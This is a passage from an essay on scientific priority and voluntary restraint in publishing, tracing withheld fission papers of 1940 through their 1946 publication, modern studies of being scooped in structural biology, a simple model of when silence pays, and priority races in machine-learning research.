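The historian Bernard Bru, who knew Doeblin's published work, discovered that the packet existed and pressed for it to be opened (Kahane, 2006, *L'affaire Doeblin*). Doeblin's brother gave permission, and the Academy opened it in 2000. That December its *Comptes rendus* devoted a special issue to the text. Doeblin had written in haste and the field had since developed its own terminology, so Bru and the mathematician Marc Yor supplied a commentary. *Comments on the life and mathematical legacy of Wolfgang Doeblin* (Bru and Yor, 2002) translates the main results into English and explains their place in current theory.

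Mathematicians accepted the claim readily. Nobody doubted the date, and Itô's reputation did not suffer from the discovery that someone else had done similar work at about the same time. Some textbooks now call the rule the Itô–Doeblin formula, though most still use Itô's name alone. Without Bru, the packet might have stayed closed until 2040, when the Academy could have opened it on its own authority. Even then, its commission would have had to recognize what was in it.

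## American papers withheld in 1940 and the careers of their authors

Between February and June 1940, physicists at Columbia and Princeton withheld four works on chain reactions from publication: a paper by Szilard, a doctoral thesis by Herbert Anderson, a measurement by Fermi and Anderson, and a letter by Louis Turner. The United States was still neutral, no law required them to withhold the work, and most of their American colleagues went on publishing about fission. Only some of the four physicists could wait years for recognition without harming their careers.

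### Szilard's reactor paper

Szilard had no job at the start of 1940. President Roosevelt had appointed an advisory committee on uranium the previous October, after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein. The committee, chaired by Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, promised $6,000 for graphite. Szilard then heard nothing for months.

He used the time to work out how a reactor might behave. In "Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon", he concluded that there was a strong possibility that a reactor would work with graphite as the moderator. On 6 February he sent a short version to John Tate at the *Physical Review* and asked that the printer wait for his telegram. He sent the full paper on 14 February. Madeline Mitchell, who had rescheduled his 1939 letter, replied that her office would keep the manuscript until he released it, because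 special treatment for one paper would complicate the printer's work.

In 1939 the Columbia authors used withheld papers to record their priority while they waited for other laboratories. In 1940 Szilard also used one to press the government to act. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, he recalled telling Einstein that he wanted to "go definitely on record". He would publish unless the government both asked him not to and took some action on chain reactions. Einstein passed this on in a letter of 7 March.

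The threat had some effect. Szilard had shown the paper to Pegram, who went to see Admiral Harold Bowen of the Navy, and the committee met again on 27 April. Briggs had at first meant to exclude Szilard and Fermi because the subject was secret, but both attended. Szilard also linked the arrival of the $6,000 to this pressure, which is doubtful because Smyth cites a memorandum of 20 February in which Briggs already reported the transfer.

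At the April meeting Briggs asked Szilard to delay publication. Szilard wrote to Tate on 23 May that considerable time might pass before he could release either manuscript. The delay hurt him less than it would have hurt most authors. He was 42, with no degree to finish and no promotion in prospect, and he cared more about getting experiments started than about publishing more papers. In November Columbia put him on its payroll under a government contract, at $4,000 a year. He said the salary was deliberately low because he had helped persuade the government to spend the money and the work might fail.

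### Paying physicists not to publish

Szilard had hoped from the beginning that Briggs's committee would do something about secrecy. Weart found among Szilard's papers a proposal to Briggs for paying some of the physicists who kept quiet. Szilard wrote that withholding a paper was a sacrifice for someone "who has not yet made a name for himself", and that nobody should ask for it without offering compensation. He suggested adding to the physicist's university salary, which might require a special fund.

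By proposing to pay only physicists without a reputation, Szilard accepted that withholding papers hurt them more than it hurt established physicists. Weart presumes that he was answering objections from younger men at Columbia, and if so, he was conceding that they had a point. The terms he and Weisskopf had cabled to Paris in 1939 were the same for everyone: a dated manuscript at a journal and a private exchange of results. A date protects a claim for later, but a young physicist has to find his next job within a year or two, and the people hiring him judge him mainly by what he has published. Fermi could withhold several papers without anyone thinking less of him.

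Extra salary might have made up for a delayed promotion, but it could not have made a physicist known to other departments. Somebody would also have had to decide which physicists were not yet established, and whether their unpublished results were good enough to have helped establish them.

Briggs's committee remained almost inactive and never reached such questions. At the April meeting, only Admiral Bowen, an observer, responded to Szilard's concern about secrecy. He suggested that the uranium scientists might get together and impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

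### Anderson's thesis

Anderson was the sort of physicist Szilard had in mind. He had helped build Columbia's cyclotron as a student and had co-written one of the two papers held in 1939. For his doctorate he measured how strongly uranium-238 absorbs neutrons as they slow down. The absorption is very strong at certain intermediate energies, and neutrons captured there are lost to the chain reaction. This loss determines the chance that a neutron slows down without being captured, which is one of the quantities in the four-factor formula. A reactor designer needs the measurement to choose the best proportions of uranium and graphite.

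Anderson spent the summer and autumn of 1939 on the measurements. Szilard later said that nobody in the United States did any experiments on chain reactions in natural uranium during those months, which is unfair to Anderson. In January 1940 Fermi decided that Anderson had done enough, and Anderson wrote up the results.

He had the galley proofs from the *Physical Review* when Szilard persuaded him, in late April, to hold the paper back. Anderson recalled in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that Szilard wanted to set a pattern for the journal and "needed a paper to withhold". Szilard was already withholding his own, but he had been asking for secrecy for more than a year, so another author's paper presumably made a more convincing example.

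This could have kept Anderson from getting his degree, since Columbia evidently expected a thesis to appear in print. Pegram gave a guarantee and deposited $75 with the university library to assure that the thesis would eventually be published, and Anderson received his doctorate in 1940. The deposit seems to be the closest anyone came to arranging Szilard's special fund, but it did nothing for Anderson's reputation outside Columbia.

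Anderson's reputation did not suffer. Agnew's *Herbert L. Anderson* lists the full paper as published in the *Physical Review* in 1950, the year Anderson became a full professor at the University of Chicago. He entered the National Academy of Sciences in 1960. Agnew also lists an item with the same title from early 1940, probably the summary of a talk, so other physicists may have known what Anderson was working on even though they could not read the results.

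Anderson was lucky that Fermi had watched him do the work and kept him as a collaborator until Fermi's death in 1954, and that from 1942 the bomb project needed people with his training. A student with a less famous supervisor, or in a subject the government did not suddenly want, would have had nobody to vouch for an unpublished thesis.

### Fermi and the absorption of carbon

In early 1940 Columbia received a ton and a half of graphite bricks bought with the committee's money. Fermi and Anderson stacked them into a pile and measured how many neutrons the carbon absorbed.

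They put a neutron source inside the pile and slid rhodium foils into slots in the bricks. As with Halban's dysprosium strips in Paris, the radioactivity of a foil showed how many neutrons had reached its slot. If carbon absorbed many neutrons, their number would fall quickly with distance from the source. The radioactivity they measured had a half-life of only 44 seconds, but the Geiger counter had to stand well away from the source, in Fermi's office down the hall. After each one-minute exposure, Anderson pulled out the source while Fermi grabbed the foil and ran to get it under the counter within twenty seconds.

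Carbon turned out to absorb very few neutrons, which made graphite a practical moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi, by Szilard's account, "really lost his temper" and thought the idea absurd. Fermi objected on principle and had little personally at stake, since he already had a Nobel Prize and a professorship. Pegram, who had released the 1939 papers, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi complied, so Anderson lost a second publication within a few months.

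Withholding the American measurement of carbon's neutron absorption may have been the most useful act of restraint in 1940. Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that the absorption was substantial. They gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which was always in short supply. Weart thinks that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though German physicists would still have had to believe it over their own measurement.

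Fermi could benefit from the result without publishing it. In May Alexander Sachs, the economist who had delivered Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, reported the low absorption to the president's aide as an argument for more support. Columbia's $40,000 contract followed in November. As with Joliot's report to the French armaments minister, a government that wanted secrecy could fund physicists on the basis of results it had seen in private.

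### Turner's letter

Late in May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner was well known in the field because he had just published a survey of everything in print on fission. The bookseller Ptak (2013), in *Louis Turner’s Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940*, counts 133 references in the survey and quotes John Wheeler calling it "great and timely".

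Slow neutrons split only the rare uranium-235, and the common uranium-238 merely absorbs them. Turner asked what happens to it afterwards. In modern notation, where e⁻ is an electron that the nucleus emits, the steps are:

²³⁸U + neutron → ²³⁹U → ²³⁹93 + e⁻ → ²³⁹94 + e⁻

Each time the nucleus emits an electron, it moves one place up the periodic table. Turner predicted that the final product, element 94 (now called plutonium), would itself be fissionable, so a reactor would turn useless uranium into new fuel. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists could separate them much more easily than two isotopes of the same element. Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb, apparently without realizing it. Szilard wrote that neither he nor Fermi had thought of the possibility.

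Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. This was an exaggeration, since Briggs had asked Szilard to wait but the committee had no policy for anyone else. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper, perhaps believing he was joining an arrangement more organized than it was.

Turner was probably the most likely of the four to be scooped. Repeating the carbon measurement required a ton or more of very pure graphite, and the thesis had taken months at a cyclotron, but a physicist who knew the literature could have arrived at Turner's idea without doing an experiment. On 15 June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley described element 93 in the *Physical Review* without connecting it with fission, and any reader who saw the connection could have reached Turner's conclusion. By December John Cockcroft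 in England was suggesting in a letter that someone should investigate plutonium, but he kept the suggestion within official channels. If a British physicist had published the idea, only the manuscript at the journal and Szilard's copy would have shown that Turner had it first.

### Breit's terms

Szilard had persuaded these authors one at a time. Around the beginning of June 1940, Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner, became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. To reach every author, he wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him papers on fission before printing them. Protests over McMillan and Abelson's letter, including some from Britain, soon strengthened his case.

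Breit told authors that a limited number of people working on the subject would read the papers his subcommittee held back. He expected to publish the papers eventually, as a book or in some other form, with their original dates and a suitable acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

Weisskopf had offered Joliot the same protection of an original date in 1939, but the acknowledgment was new. Readers might suspect that referees had found fault with a paper that appeared years after its date. A printed explanation would remove that suspicion and give the author some honour for having waited. But Breit said only that he expected to publish, without naming a year, and he offered no income in the meantime. His offer was less useful to a physicist who had just finished a doctorate than the salary supplement Szilard had proposed.

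The editors and other leading scientists agreed, and within weeks Breit's group was deciding which American papers on fission could appear. There is little evidence that anyone agreed because of the credit terms. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects "essentially on a war basis". In those six months Germany had occupied Denmark, Norway and the Low Countries, and its army was now pursuing the remaining French forces. As an established laboratory director, Lawrence did not need Breit's promises about credit. He may also have wanted to seem cooperative because McMillan and Abelson's letter had come from his university.

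The order of events also suggests that the terms were secondary. Szilard, Anderson, Fermi and Turner had all already agreed to delay publication when Breit offered his terms. Anderson remembered the German threat to France as the reason Szilard succeeded in 1940 after failing in 1939.

Breit's plan also made it less risky to withhold a paper, because it worked through the journal editors. In 1939 a physicist who withheld a paper had to trust every rival to do the same. Under the plan, if an American rival submitted a paper, the journal sent it to Breit too. Within the United States, at least, this protected physicists from being scooped better than any acknowledgment could. War work also soon gave most physicists jobs that did not require new publications. According to Smyth, the number of papers referred to the committee fell almost to nothing as a result.

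### A silence that readers could notice

The *Physical Review* still printed work on fission from abroad. In 1940 it published a letter by two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, who had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. Ptak says the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists but became publicly invisible after publication.

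By the usual account, Flerov looked through foreign journals in 1942 for responses to the discovery. He found none, noticed that the well-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. The details are less certain than retellings suggest. A reader in the online discussion *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld* (2005) quotes a shorter version, which mentions only an unnamed Soviet scientist who drew this conclusion from American silence. Soviet intelligence had also begun to report on British bomb research by then, so the inference probably did not start the Soviet programme.

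If the story is true, Flerov's ordinary interest in credit helped give the secret away, because he was checking whether anyone had taken up his work. Breit's terms could protect physicists whose papers were withheld, but a specialist could still notice that papers were missing. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, which helped hide the gap only while physicists were free to write them.

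### What the journal printed in 1946

When Smyth's official history came out in August 1945, the authors were still waiting for publication. Smyth hoped that journals would print at least some of the papers so that the authors could receive "proper professional credit". He named Fermi, Szilard and Anderson together for the spring 1940 measurements on carbon and on absorption in uranium-238. This recognized them publicly, but readers could not tell from it that one of these topics had been the subject of Anderson's thesis.

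In March 1946 Tate decided to publish and sent Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a list of eighteen letters and articles that authors had voluntarily withheld. The correspondence survives in the Society's files, and APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) quotes from it. Tate had consulted the authors, who all wanted to publish. Condon agreed that more delay would only hold up research, but he worried about "spy scare hysteria" and suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had led the committee on declassifying the bomb project's research. Tolman answered that such a paper belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to consult anyone. He still advised Tate, as a matter of prudence, to ask the officer in charge of declassification.

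Many of the papers appeared in the April issue. Turner's letter seems to have appeared in the same volume, almost six years after he wrote it. Two of the other papers were letters from Berkeley on the discovery of plutonium. The first, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), was dated 28 January 1941. According to a note, the journal had received it that day and the authors had "voluntarily withheld" it until the end of the war. The note was a plain version of the acknowledgment Breit had promised.

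In *Early History of Heavy Isotope Research at Berkeley*, Seaborg reconstructed those months from his correspondence and his group's notebooks. The printed date, 28 January 1941, is the day he wrote a report to Abelson, who was by then secretary of the government's uranium committee. Seaborg gave the main part of the report to Breit for the *Physical Review*'s files on 1 May 1942, fifteen months later. The date therefore shows correctly when the group had the result, but not when the journal received it. Nobody seems to have disputed the claim, and Abelson's office could have confirmed when the report arrived, but the editor relied on the authors for a date he had not recorded himself.

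Tate had to consider dates again when Szilard tried to publish his reactor paper. A few days after submitting it in 1940, Szilard had found an error on one page, corrected it, and mailed himself a photocopy of the new page, postmarked 21 February. In May 1946 he sent Tate a shortened version of the paper, with the postmarked page as evidence, and asked him to change the paper's date from 16 to 21 February. The editors refused the shortened version and offered to print the paper only as originally submitted. Tate later accepted the corrected page and said that notes added in 1946 should be few and mostly limited to corrections. This was sensible, since readers can trust an old date only if the author has not rewritten the paper with later knowledge.

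Szilard accepted these conditions in August. By then the Army had asked him not to publish for the time being and had mentioned objections from the Patent Office that he did not understand. The government was seeking a patent on the reactor in his and Fermi's names, which may explain the objections. He had written the paper before the government began paying for uranium research and had withheld it by choice, but he could no longer release it as easily. The journal apparently never printed it. It appeared in a volume of his collected works in 1972, eight years after his death.

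### The plutonium prize

The Berkeley chemists were early in their careers when they withheld their discovery. Glenn Seaborg and Joseph Kennedy were instructors, and Arthur Wahl was a second-year graduate student. Seaborg had assigned him the chemistry of element 93 as his doctoral topic.

The Berkeley group knew how close their rivals could be. In January 1941 Seaborg, Kennedy and another student sent the *Physical Review* a letter on radioactive protactinium. It appeared on 1 February beside a letter from Columbia announcing similar results. If the Berkeley group had withheld their letter, only the Columbia physicists would have been in print. Withholding the plutonium discovery was less risky, because Breit's arrangement covered American competitors and no one abroad seems to have published the discovery before 1946.

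McMillan's share of the credit depended partly on a private letter. He had started looking for element 94 before he left Berkeley for war work in Massachusetts. In November 1940 Seaborg wrote to him, offering that he and his colleagues continue the search as McMillan's collaborators, and McMillan agreed. McMillan's name is on the first plutonium paper but not on the second, which Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy sent in March 1941 with the chemical confirmation. Seaborg could have gone ahead without asking, and outside readers would not have known for the five years that the papers were withheld.

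In 1951 McMillan and Seaborg shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their discoveries in the chemistry of the elements beyond uranium. Withholding the plutonium letters had not prevented them from winning, and the bomb had made plutonium far more famous than a journal could have. Wahl and Kennedy did not share the prize, although their names were on both letters. Abelson, who had published the discovery of element 93 with McMillan in June 1940 while Turner's paper was waiting at the same journal, did not share it either.

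## What being second costs, and when a dated record makes silence worthwhile

The physicists who kept papers back in 1940 could only guess how much credit they would lose if a rival published first. The French group had feared in 1939 that others would overshadow it, and Szilard wanted to pay young physicists for their silence, but neither had any figures. Two economists have since measured the loss among biologists who study the shapes of proteins. It is smaller than the biologists expect, but it grows with delay and is greatest for people without a reputation.

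### Why the first discoverer gets most of the credit

A scientist who shares a result a month after someone else gets much less recognition for it. Merton's explanation of recognition as the discoverer's reward for sharing a result does not account for this difference. In *Toward a New Economics of Science*, the economists Dasgupta and David (1994) argued that the second team gets less because it cannot convince its colleagues that it would have succeeded unaided, since anyone can copy a result once it is in print.

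A dated record solves this problem if the date is earlier than the rival's publication. Galileo made such a record in 1610, when he announced in an anagram that Saturn looked like a triple star. Rivals could not read the anagram, and he could unscramble it if anyone else claimed the observation. But a date proves only that the work was independent. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* describes disclosure as the first step in establishing priority. Scientists hand a finding over to the community and expect acknowledgment in return. By that standard, a scientist who deposits a sealed record gives colleagues nothing to acknowledge until somebody opens it.

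In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defended rewarding only the first discoverer, however close the others were. He treated rewards as a way to divide effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Society gains little when a second team reaches the same goal, so there is little reason to reward it. This argument assumes that society wants the discovery, but the rule still rewards whoever publishes first even if publication would do harm.

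A scientist who wants credit for a partial result can publish it at once, or keep it secret and use the head start to reach the next result. Strevens (2017) argued that scientists who want to be first will keep their work secret until they have made a discovery, and would need something like a social contract to share earlier. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replied that the wish for credit is often enough to make them share earlier, because they can claim credit for intermediate results.

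In Heesen's model, several scientists race through the stages of one project. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish it and collect the credit, but publishing lets rivals start on the next stage immediately. Holding the result back preserves the lead, though a rival who then publishes that stage or a later one takes the credit for everything still unpublished.

A scientist's credit rate for a stage is the credit for that stage divided by the average time the scientist takes to complete it. Heesen proves that credit-seeking scientists will all publish every stage as soon as they complete it if no scientist's credit rate rises from one stage to a later one.

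Two of his examples show how much depends on this condition. Both involve two scientists and two stages worth 16 units of credit each.

- **Equally hard stages, with one scientist three times as fast as the other.** If both publish as they go, the faster can expect 24 units and the slower 8. Holding back the first stage would reduce these to 23.25 and 5.75, so both publish.
- **Equally fast scientists, with a second stage that takes a third as long as the first.** If both publish as they go, each can expect 16 units. Either could raise this to 17 by holding back the first stage, so both hold it back.

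Scientists sometimes publish early and regret it. Heesen mentions the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes, who published the theory of the laser and then lost the race to build one, at least partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

A scientist gives up more by withholding a dangerous result than by delaying one for a head start. Heesen's secretive scientists expect to publish everything at the end, whereas an author worried about harm may never publish. In either example, if one scientist never published, the other would eventually collect all 32 units. Heesen suggests that institutions can get more work shared by giving credit for it. Encouraging restraint this way would be much harder, because colleagues cannot credit a paper they do not know exists.

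### Races between protein laboratories

It is hard to measure what scientists lose by being second, because they often abandon a project when a rival publishes first and leave no record of the work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided this problem by studying structural biology, the field that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals in this field require authors to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive records the date and hides the structure, even from the journal's editor and reviewers, until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure anyway. The economists could therefore see finished projects that were never published.

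Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two or more teams had deposited the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see another's result. The winner was the team whose structure was released first. They left out near ties, with releases less than two weeks apart. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

Teams from the top fifty universities won somewhat more often than they lost, so winning was not quite random. But the teams' past records predicted only a 6 percent difference in citations, and adjusting for differences between the teams hardly changed the results.

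The losing teams did moderately worse than the winners. Their papers were 2.6 percentage points less likely to appear at all and about 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. They received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, so the loser of a race received about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations.

Most of the loss in citations came from editors' choices. When Hill and Stein compared winners and losers published in the same journal, the citation gap shrank to 4 percent. Scooped papers sometimes appeared in leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, but 90 percent of those were already under review when the rival's work came out. An editor who accepts a paper and promises to print it later may therefore protect much of what the author stands to lose. John Tate did something close to this at the *Physical Review*.

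Three other findings bear on who can afford to wait:

- **Delay.** Papers released within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those released about eight months later lost around half. Some of this may reflect differences between the teams, since a team can choose to slow down after losing.
- **Experience.** Over the next five years, scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less received 34 percent fewer citations to their other work if they lost a race. More experienced scientists received 16 percent fewer. The newer scientists were also 12 percent less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences. After ten years the effects were smaller and too uncertain to measure well.
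- **Reputation.** When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it took 65 percent of the citations. When an obscure laboratory won, it took only 46 percent, so the famous loser still came out ahead.

These differences support Szilard's idea of compensating only physicists who were not yet well known. If a stranger had published the absorption of carbon before Fermi did, many physicists would probably still have cited Fermi, but Herbert Anderson, who was finishing his doctorate, could not have counted on being cited.

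Every losing team in these races had a dated deposit from before the winner's release, so the 21 percent loss occurred despite proof of independent work. Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out received 28 percent fewer citations. The difference does not measure the value of a dated record, because these teams also took longer, added more structures to their papers and could learn from the winner's. Scientists in this field judge who was first by the release date, even though the archive also records the date of deposit.

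### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and that a rival then published the result in *Science*. The 822 people who answered, about 9 percent of those invited, were much too pessimistic about the consequences. The last column below covers similar races, in which the loser was beaten early and one of the papers appeared in a top journal.

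| | Biologists' estimate | All projects or races | Similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the losing paper is published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". Part of the gap in the first row may arise because Hill and Stein defined a race narrowly. A biologist may feel beaten by a paper on a related question that they would not have counted. Either way, authors decide whether to wait based on what they expect to lose, so exaggerated fears make restraint harder.

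The same fears make scientists hurry. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the archive's technical scores, which show how precise a structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. It predicts from a protein's known features how many citations its structure would attract, then compares the most promising tenth of structures with the least promising. The most promising were more likely to be in a race, took over two months less to finish, and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit many structures and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the lower quality is not only because important proteins are harder to solve.

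Other biologists later repeated much of the hurried work and recovered most of the lost quality. The best version of a structure came out about four years after the first, on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Authors who rush to publish presumably also have less time to consider whether a result is dangerous. A dated record might not slow them down. If colleagues settled priority by the date of deposit, authors would have a reason to rush their deposits instead, as Blondlot seems to have done with his N-rays.

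### How far the findings carry over

Hill and Stein suspect that researchers lose less by being second in a field like economics than in structural biology. A protein has one structure, so two papers on it largely duplicate each other. Two economists studying the minimum wage will use different data and methods, so the second paper may still be worth reading. Pure mathematicians may lose more than experimenters, because a second proof of the same theorem adds less than a second measurement, which experimenters value as a check.

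Like a protein structure, the number of neutrons released in fission had a single right answer, but the first two estimates in 1939 disagreed, so the slower group's paper was still valuable.

Hill and Stein tested the link between competition and haste in other fields by surveying scientists, 8,237 of whom gave complete responses. They told some respondents that a rival was very probably working on the same project, and others that a rival was unlikely. Structural biologists who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who did not. Expecting a rival shortened the planned time in every field, including condensed-matter physics, and in nearly all fields scientists also planned fewer checks. The projects were hypothetical, but the responses suggest that scientists in many fields react to rivals in much the same way.

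The figures on lost credit are harder to apply to the physicists of 1940. The losing biologists usually published within months of the winner, while Louis Turner waited almost six years, and nobody has measured the loss after such a long delay. Citations also leave out prizes, which may go to only a few people, and patents. Biologists can rarely patent a protein's structure, but when a discovery can be patented, the runner-up can lose everything.

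### A model of the choice

A simple calculation shows how a dated record and trust in rivals combine. The model and its numbers are made up for illustration. An author has a finished result and can publish now or withhold it until the danger has passed. The quantities are:

- V, the credit for publishing first
- q, the chance that a rival publishes while the author waits
- d, the share of V that the author receives later if no rival has published
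- r, the share of V that the author receives later if a rival has published
- H, the weight the author gives to preventing the harm, in the same units as V

An author who publishes receives V and prevents nothing. One who withholds has a chance 1 − q of receiving dV and preventing the harm, and a chance q of receiving only rV, with the harm done anyway. Withholding is better if

(1 − q)(dV + H) + qrV > V

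which rearranges to

(1 − q)H > V[1 − (1 − q)d − qr]

Dividing both sides by 1 − q separates two costs:

H > V(1 − d) + V(1 − r) × q/(1 − q)

The term V(1 − d) is the loss from waiting even if every rival stays silent. The other term is the credit lost if a rival publishes, multiplied by the chance that one does. A dated record reduces only the second term, by raising r.

With V = 10 and d = 0.8, the author must give the harm at least this much weight:

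| Chance that a rival publishes (q) | Poor protection (r = 0.3) | Good protection (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 20 |

If rivals are as likely as not to publish, good protection reduces the required weight from 9 to 4, which could change a moderately worried author's mind. If rivals are almost certain to publish, it reduces the weight from 65 to 20, but few authors will value preventing the harm at twice the credit for the discovery.

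The required weight is still 20 even though r now equals d, which means the author loses no more credit if a rival publishes than from the delay alone. The author still gives up 2 units of credit by waiting, with only one chance in ten of preventing anything. A better record cannot improve those odds, and the silence will probably fail. Increasing trust helps more, since lowering q from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the required weight from 65 to 9 even with poor protection. Gregory Breit's screening of American papers lowered q in 1940.

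H also reflects the author's doubts about the danger. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent. With q at 0.5 and poor protection, an author who put the chance of harm that low would find silence worthwhile only if preventing a harm that was otherwise certain were worth at least 90 to them, nine times the credit for the paper.

Hill and Stein's figures can stand in for q and r. The biologists' estimates correspond to q = 0.27 and r = 0.41, which require H to be about 4.2. The measured values, q = 0.03 and r = 0.79, require only about 2.1. On these numbers, exaggerated fear doubles the H needed to make silence worthwhile. However, the 3 percent risk covers only the few months before publication. If it recurred every four months, the total risk would be about 37 percent over five years, and r would fall as the delay grew.

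Institutions can help authors in other ways. *PLoS Biology* considers papers that confirm a recently published result, which raises r for anyone a rival has beaten. Szilard's proposed salary supplement would have paid the author directly. In this example, with good protection, a payment worth 2 units would make up for the author's whole loss from waiting, whatever the rivals did.

q is fixed in the model, but in practice an author's silence may persuade others to keep silent too, though only if they know about it. A sealed deposit that others don't know about protects its author's claim but doesn't reassure them.

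### When one publisher is enough

Rivals may also publish because they think it is safe. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all mean well and judge the step as well as they can, some judge it wrongly, and the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

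Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, and each of five laboratories has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With twenty laboratories, it is about 88 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position be slower to act alone, for example by comparing their reasons or accepting a majority vote, as Fermi did over the Columbia papers. But the majority may be too cautious, and deferring to it would then delay useful work. Consulting others also requires knowing who else has the result, and in 1939 neither Joliot nor Szilard had a full list.

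Even when every laboratory agrees that a result is dangerous, one that would prefer universal silence may still publish because it expects another to do so and does not want to come second. A dated record helps in that situation, but it does not stop a laboratory that sincerely believes the result is harmless. Discussion might change that laboratory's mind, but it would not protect the credit of a laboratory that already agrees about the danger.

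Joliot's refusal fits the credit problem better than the curse, because he accepted the reasons for waiting but did not trust every laboratory to wait. Fermi probably would not have changed his view even if his priority had been better protected, because he disagreed about the danger and the principle.

The two problems also make each other worse. An author who hopes for credit may find it easier to believe that a result is safe. Rivals' misjudgments also make silence riskier for the author, who loses credit whatever a rival's reason for publishing. If each of five rivals has a 10 percent chance of publishing by mistake, the author in the model needs an H of about 7 when protection is poor. With twenty such rivals, the author needs an H of about 53, even if none of them cares about being first.

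## Priority races and restraint among machine-learning researchers

Many research groups compete in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at one leading conference in 2020, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral study based on 42 interviews with people in AI research. Most of these organisations build on the same published techniques, so a laboratory that withholds a result can expect another to reach it, often within months.

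### How a claim gets its date

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, in papers of about eight pages. The first author is often a junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last is the senior researcher who supervised it. Employers advertise for people with first-author papers at these conferences, and universities and companies look at publications when deciding promotions. A student without such a paper is in much the same position as Herbert Anderson with his unprinted thesis, but few have someone as eminent as Fermi to vouch for them.

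Reviewing takes months, so authors often also post the paper on arXiv, a public server that shows the date of each submission and keeps every later version. But arXiv makes the paper public along with the date, whereas in 1939 the Columbia physicists could get a date from the *Physical Review* while the journal held their text. An author who wants a date today without showing the text needs another method, such as a hash commitment, which involves publishing a short code computed from the document.

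Companies often skip the conferences and announce results in blog posts, technical reports or posts on X. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues searched for papers led by researchers at 317 private AI companies, each worth more than a billion dollars. More than half had none, 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. Eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers. Although the count excludes blog posts and technical reports, few of OpenAI's researchers can have much of a publication record from their work there.

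In September 2026 two groups of mathematicians found out how little time they had once an AI company started working on their subject. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had spent about a year privately using AI models to study how the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they had their main results on 15 August and a computer-checked proof a week later. They then began turning the models' arguments into papers that people could read.

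OpenAI had meanwhile heard rumours that somebody had solved two famous problems. On 1 September it put a new model to work on several others, eventually running about 10,000 copies at once. After 88 hours it had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster and Alpöge had started with a lead of more than two weeks, but OpenAI announced its proof twelve hours after Buckmaster announced their work, Quanta Magazine reports.

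A quarrel over credit followed. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pushed to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. The two sides give different accounts of those conversations. OpenAI said it had not looked at the two men's data but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

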